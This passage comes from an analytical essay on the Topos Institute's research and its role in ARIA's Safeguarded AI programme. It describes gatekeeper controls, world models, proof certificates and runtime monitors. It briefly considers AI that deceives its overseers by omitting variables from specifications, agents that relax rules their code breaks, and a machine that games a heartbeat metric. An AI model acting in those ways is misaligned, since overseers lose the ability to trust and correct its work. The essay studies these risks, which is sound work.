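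Auditors check whether Topos spent its money properly, not whether the public benefited. In its current plan, Topos also promises to seek outside evaluation of the quality and social effects of its research. This would be much more useful for judging its theory of change than another clean audit.

### Targets and findings

Both strategic plans contain targets that an outsider can check, at least in principle. The first covered 2021–2024 and the second covers 2025–2028.

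| Plan | Target | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | Two campuses of 20–30 staff | Offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The Topos Institute's tax return gives 19 employees in California for the whole of 2023. For Oxford, no public figure found |
| 2021–2024 | A tool that is best practice in one field by mid-2023 | Not met in epidemiology, where Wolchover reported in March 2026 that StockFlow had yet to spread. No other field found |
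| 2021–2024 | 1,000 trainees | No public figure found |
| 2025–2028 | A hundred people who use one Topos tool every week by mid-2026 | No public figure found |

The staffing result is probably weaker than it looks because the tax form counts everyone who was on the payroll at any time in the calendar year.

Topos taught 20 epidemiologists to use AlgebraicJulia at a summer school, and its *Community building* page describes a summer programme in which young researchers work with a mentor in Berkeley. By the end of 2024, its YouTube channel had over 12,500 subscribers. Whether Topos trained close to 1,000 people depends on whether watching a lecture counts as training.

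The target of a hundred weekly users is the best of the four because it counts only people for whom the tool is "an essential component of their workflows". A hundred is also a modest number for software that Fong compares to the spreadsheet. Topos could presumably count CatColab's active users, or ask them how much they depend on it, and publish the results. In January 2026, six months before the deadline, Topos wrote that CatColab had only just become ready for serious conversations with experts in other fields. It therefore seems unlikely that a hundred people would depend on it by the summer, although users of an older Topos tool would also have counted.

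### Epidemiologists and climate modellers

Topos has come closest to outside use in epidemiology. In its 2022 annual report, it described a pilot at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, where researchers were using its methods to build models of malaria. In the opening letter, Fong called the interaction of influenza and COVID-19 in California that winter an important case study, but according to details later in the report, researchers at the state's health department had only "reached out with interest" in using AlgebraicJulia for this.

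Three and a half years later, Wolchover found that StockFlow had not caught on among epidemiologists. Leinster told her it was serious work and people could really use it. Osgood teaches it to his students and hopes they will take it into the profession. He helped develop the software, so his enthusiasm is not evidence of wider demand, but starting with students is sensible because they have no old models to give up.

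Experienced modellers have reasons to keep the models they have. Amar Hadzihasanovic, an applied category theorist at Tallinn University of Technology, told Wolchover that when he and his colleagues suggest rebuilding a model from first principles, people ask how long it will take. He concedes that they must put in a great deal of work before they see any benefit. Climate modellers have an especially strong case for refusing, because their models already work and scientists have spent decades comparing the results with observations. Scientists would have to test a rebuilt model again before they trusted it as much, even if its parts fitted together more cleanly.

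Applied category theorists reply that more rigorous joins would make climate models stronger, more flexible and better able to take in new information. They also expect the effort to prove worthwhile as systems become more complex and interconnected and as AI takes on more of the work. This forecast is plausible, but a laboratory whose grant ends in two years can reasonably decline to act on it. The reply would be more convincing if someone rebuilt part of a working model with such joins and measured what the rebuilding cost and which errors it exposed.

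Fong told FreakTakes that Topos would have to succeed on many smaller problems before taking on the large climate models. He would like to build tools for an ARIA programme on early warnings of climate tipping points. In late 2026 Topos was recruiting a postdoctoral researcher in Oxford to work on ecological modelling. If ecologists have less invested in large existing models than climate scientists do, they will have less to lose by trying something new.

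## How AI and AI safety entered the mission

Topos was working with AI safety researchers within months of opening. In May 2021 it held an online summit called Finding the Right Abstractions with researchers from several safety groups, chiefly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematical foundations of safe superhuman AI. Spivak organised it with Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker at the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid for it.

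The organisers believed that the central concepts of AI safety, such as agency and control, lacked good mathematical definitions, and that category theorists might be able to supply them. They wanted the two groups to talk about existential risk and human flourishing, learn how each other thought, and find joint projects. The participants met on six mornings over three weeks in a virtual room, where they moved avatars towards the people they wanted to talk to.

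### Questions without tools

Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, attended as the summit's recorder. He reports in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that many conversations followed the same pattern. A safety researcher would ask how to control an AI, and a category theorist would ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. When someone worried about a machine that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal, someone else would ask whether a profit-maximising corporation was already such a machine.

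Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see why this would frustrate people trying to solve an urgent problem. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard no one explicitly try to move from picking a concept apart to offering tools for dealing with it.

Hirsh did have an idea of what such tools might look like. Mathematicians escaped Russell's paradox by giving up the assumption that every description defines a set and adding rules for building new sets from old ones. Hirsh thought researchers could treat "control" or "truth" in the same way, replacing a universal assumption with a structure that serves the same purpose. His most concrete example was Garrabrant's lecture on how to infer causes from statistical data without fixing the variables in advance. But Garrabrant worked at MIRI, so the example is better evidence that good abstractions are valuable than of what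 the category theorists had contributed. Hirsh suggested another summit, where both groups would test whether any of the abstractions were suited to the task.

### A plan for modelling the world

Topos mentioned safe AI only briefly when it presented its first strategic plan. In June 2023, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as "davidad", and Topos researcher Owen Lynch published a much more specific proposal on its blog. Dalrymple had already recorded an introductory conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of Topos's early donors, for the 2021 summit.

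davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, set out to find a common mathematical framework for world models. A world model is a formal model of the part of the world in which an AI system would act, and people use it to judge the system's actions beforehand. A model of a power grid, for example, has to combine continuous physics, switches that are either on or off, random weather, and people whose behaviour nobody can describe with exact probabilities. Modellers usually handle these with different kinds of mathematics. The two wanted to translate between them and to join the resulting models.

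They expected that nobody would be able to solve most such models exactly, but that modellers could still use a precise definition to check faster approximations. They contrasted this with a model that exists only as 100,000 lines of loosely specified Python, whose behaviour on new inputs nobody can predict.

They wrote the question that a world model should answer as

Pr( *Q*(*x*(*t*)) | *o*, do *a* ).

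Here *o* is what people have observed, *a* is a possible action, *x*(*t*) is the future course of the system, and *Q* is a yes-or-no question about that course, such as whether a power line overloads. The "do" means that somebody forces the action, whatever circumstances usually lead to it. This matters because if operators discharge their batteries whenever a shortage threatens, the records will link discharging with blackouts even though it helps to prevent them.

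As davidad and Lynch acknowledged, their technical approaches might fail, and the programme could occupy a large community for decades. They conjectured that one framework could cover both random dynamics and causal reasoning, and called this the more speculative part. They were more confident about category theory, which they considered the only intellectual tradition mature and broad enough to have a chance. Their list of conjectures is weak support for that claim, and they did not compare category theory in detail with any rival.

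Topos also took part in policy discussions. It organised the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good jointly with Singapore's government, according to its community-building page. Fong wrote about the conference on the blog in February 2024.

### From a blog post to a public programme

Dalrymple became a programme director at ARIA and launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees for AI. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which would check a powerful AI's proposals against a world model and a set of safety conditions before letting them through. The programme depended on a language for writing such models. According to ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), other teams were to implement this language, build an interface for it, train AI systems to work in it and use it on real problems. Lynch spoke at the Birmingham meeting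 ARIA held to find research questions for the language.

Lynch and his Topos colleagues Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers then won ARIA funding for a project on it. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, writes that their move to Britain gave Topos its second branch. He begins the post by observing that applied category theorists were flocking to AI "because that's where the money is". Six months later, Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, described the British branch as "largely funded by ARIA".

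The branch has an important role in the programme. Myers was supposed to integrate the formalisms that many other teams were designing, which Baez called a huge job in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). Libkind and Myers co-lead the programme's theory work, according to *Sophie Libkind*, her profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

The man who had set out this research agenda on Topos's blog later directed the public programme that paid Topos to pursue it. Such overlaps are common in small fields, and ARIA published its account of the Birmingham meeting in the interest of open competition. But the grant is only weak evidence that outsiders independently found the mathematics promising.

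### The power grid

Fong explained the safety argument to FreakTakes with the example of the UK's power grid. An AI system might help distribute the load or advise on where to build new power stations, but nobody would want it to learn by causing blackouts. The argument has four steps:

1. Experts from the relevant fields build a shared world model of the grid.
2. They state the constraints that any acceptable plan must satisfy.
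3. The AI proposes a plan, and they test it inside the model.
4. They put the plan into practice only when they have enough evidence that it meets the constraints.

Suppose the AI proposes a schedule for charging and discharging the grid's batteries, and the experts will accept at most a 0.2% chance of an overload in the next day. If the model calculates a 0.1% chance, the schedule passes. But if the experts know only that demand will fall within a certain range, the model might calculate a chance between 0.1% and 0.3%. The schedule then fails, because it has to be acceptable in the worst case. The experts might also compare the schedule with doing nothing, since a grid that nobody adjusts can fail too.

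Simulations cover only the cases that somebody runs. The programme therefore also wants certificates, which are mathematical objects that may be hard to find but are easy to check. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. A very simple one shows how they work. Let *x* be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target of 50 hertz, and suppose that a controller makes this difference change at the rate d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*, where *k* is positive. Define *V* = *x*². Then

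d*V*/d*t* = 2*x* · d*x*/d*t* = −2*kx*²,

which is negative unless *x* is already zero. The frequency therefore moves back towards 50 hertz from any starting point, and nobody has to simulate them all.

Nobody could realistically find a suitable *V* by hand for a grid controlled by a neural network. An AI would search for one, and a small, trusted program would check it. Engineers would also like to certify parts of the grid separately and combine the results, which is a problem for compositional mathematics. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Myers and Matteo Capucci on combining Lyapunov functions this way.

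### Where a guarantee can fail

A certificate proves something only about the model. If the experts left out thousands of home batteries that all respond to the same price signal at once, the real frequency could swing away from 50 hertz even though the proof was valid. The constraints can also be wrong. If they rule out only overloads, the AI may satisfy them by cutting off a town.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the proof limits the chance of harm to 0.2%, and that the experts are 95% confident in the model. If they can promise nothing when the model is wrong, the best overall limit they can offer is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002, or about 5.2%. Improving the model could lower this figure far more than strengthening the proof would. This is a good argument for tools like CatColab, in which experts can inspect and challenge one another's assumptions, but only if doing so helps them find more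 of the missing batteries, which nobody has yet shown.

Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these with particular care. She also wants monitors that compare the model with incoming observations while a system is running. A monitor would help if it detected the batteries early enough and the operators had a safe way to take over.

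In the comments on Baez's post about the Bristol meeting, a reader named Alex objected that filtering a neural network's output was not enough, because networks can be deceptive, and called for a theory of what happens inside them. Baez, comparing the network to a genie, replied that Dalrymple was designing a box for it and was deliberately agnostic about the genie itself. The box would check each answer and let out only the appropriate ones.

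This reply is good as long as the AI only supplies answers. In Ammann's version, AI agents also help people write the world models and specifications, and a deceptive agent could leave out the variable that matters. Her open questions include the related worry that how much AI can help people depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

Another commenter, Alexander Prähauser, argued that attempts to control AI under capitalism would turn authoritarian, and that the designers of the safeguards would class a serious socialist movement as unsafe. Even if one rejects his politics, somebody has to decide which outcomes count as harm, and safeguards backed by proof will enforce that decision whether or not it was fair. ARIA has funded research into how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks, but those people may well fail to agree.

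Baez had a different reservation and decided not to join Safeguarded AI, although his work on joining epidemiological models had helped inspire the theory of systems that Myers brought to it. Baez was glad that category theorists were working on safety instead of on more powerful AI, but pointed out that they could also stay out of AI altogether. Capucci, who has his own project in the programme, answered that better control of electric grids was vital to the ecological transition. He conceded that category theorists work at too abstract a level to exclude harmful uses, and thought the best they could do was encourage good ones and be politically active.

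Dalrymple hopes for a use of the software that illustrates this concern. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he suggests that leading AI companies could use the open-source toolkit to train their next models in formal reasoning. Those models would probably be better at proving that code is safe, but they might also be better at many other tasks.

### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

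Rapid progress in AI has changed the programme twice. In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, because Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the modelling and verification tools. Then it cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director by the end of April 2026, and Dalrymple had become an adviser.

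The reason for the turn to cybersecurity is a bigger problem for the original safety argument than the cancelled funding. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of using powerful AI than open access through a chat interface. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency says that progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Even if its mathematics is good, a gatekeeper cannot protect against a model that people can use without it.

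The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by having AI agents write software that comes with proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Safeguarded AI is due to run until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the Topos project as active, while several other theory projects have closed. The agency is also accepting rolling applications for cybersecurity work. Ammann still includes energy grids among the possible uses, but the cancelled phase would have been the obvious place to try Fong's example. For now, the example illustrates the argument but has not been tried on a working grid.

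### Cheap code and strict frames

In 2026 two senior researchers at Topos published arguments about AI that do not depend on gatekeepers. Patterson's argument, in the essay for Ink & Switch that contains his flight-data example, is about what happens when language models write most of the code.

Programmers keep a large program coherent partly through a shared understanding that nobody has fully written down. When a change fits badly, an experienced programmer notices and may rethink the design. Patterson argues that a language model instead makes whatever change is easiest. It produces working code with little effort, but the program as a whole gradually becomes longer and less coherent. People are also less likely to catch the problem, because reviewing code is more passive and more boring than writing it. Patterson thinks this strengthens the case for frames that are strict but easy to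 change.

The claim that code now takes little effort to produce is plainly right. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working autonomously, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test is weaker evidence about coherence, since a program can work well and still be very hard to change. Patterson offers no measurements of the decline he describes, and he says only that coding agents behave this way "at present". Better models may learn to stop and rethink as good engineers do. In his own experiments, language models were already good at proposing plausible rules for a dataset, though some of the rules were false.

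Strict rules would still be worth having, because even excellent programmers make mistakes. But if the rules are easy to change, an agent whose work breaks a rule might simply relax it, a danger Patterson doesn't discuss. Somebody would have to decide which changes an agent may make by itself, and check the ones that weaken a rule.

Patterson also considers the suggestion that people should stop looking at formal models and judge only whether the results are satisfactory. He replies that building a model forces people to clarify their ideas, and that handing the work over entirely to AI would weaken human capability and agency. This part of his case doesn't depend on AI being bad at modelling, so it will still hold as AI improves. But it will persuade fewer people, since many just want the program to work.

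### Does the machine care?

In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) argues that today's computers do not care about what they work on. He provisionally describes caring about something as seeing a possibility for it and remaining faithful to that possibility, even if this means giving up one's current model, measurement or goal. He imagines a computer that looks after a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It might install a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise the measurement had become meaningless and rush to the bedside.

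Spivak adds that language models in 2026 do a poor job for him unless he keeps watching them. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the rebuilt bioinformatics toolkit. He might reply that engineers can compare a rebuilt program with the original, and that most worthwhile projects have no original.

The heartbeat example raises a harder problem, because a current language model can easily explain why a recording doesn't keep anyone alive, and an agent built on it may reject the trick without being told to. Spivak could answer that the model learned this from training data written by people who cared. But if he credits every sensible action by a machine to human care, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against him. He does bet that people will one day invent machines that care, but admits that he doesn't know how to specify the essential part, making the machine want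 things to go well.

However this question is settled, whoever looks after the patient or the power grid has to keep checking that the measurements still track what people want to protect. An AI could do some of that checking, but people would then need reasons to trust its checks.

### What changed in the mission

AI became less prominent in Topos's plans while it was taking on this work. In 2022, Topos wanted its tools to provide a foundation for solving problems such as safe AI. In its 2025–2028 plan, it wants them to help diverse groups cooperate on "complex, systemic issues", and it gives public health and scientific research as examples of fields in which to show that the tools are useful. The plan lists "risks from emerging technologies" last among five social concerns, after inequality and poverty.

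The move from "integrated cognition" to "collective sense-making" also puts more emphasis on people, but it had a precedent in the Topos Institute's *Annual Report 2022*, where one research theme included the question of how "we collectively make sense of the world". The same theme covered intelligence that emerges from interactions between people, corporations and technologies, so AI fell within it but was not its main subject.

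AI safety has become central to the funding of Topos's British branch, though not of the Californian organisation, and to one major application of the mathematics. The stated mission is still to help people combine what they know. AI safety work has suited that mission well so far, because a language for world models is also useful to epidemiologists, and Safeguarded AI supports CatColab, which Topos wants for many other purposes. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity may suit it less well, because verifying a firewall is valuable but does little to help an oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist agree on what they mean by "water".
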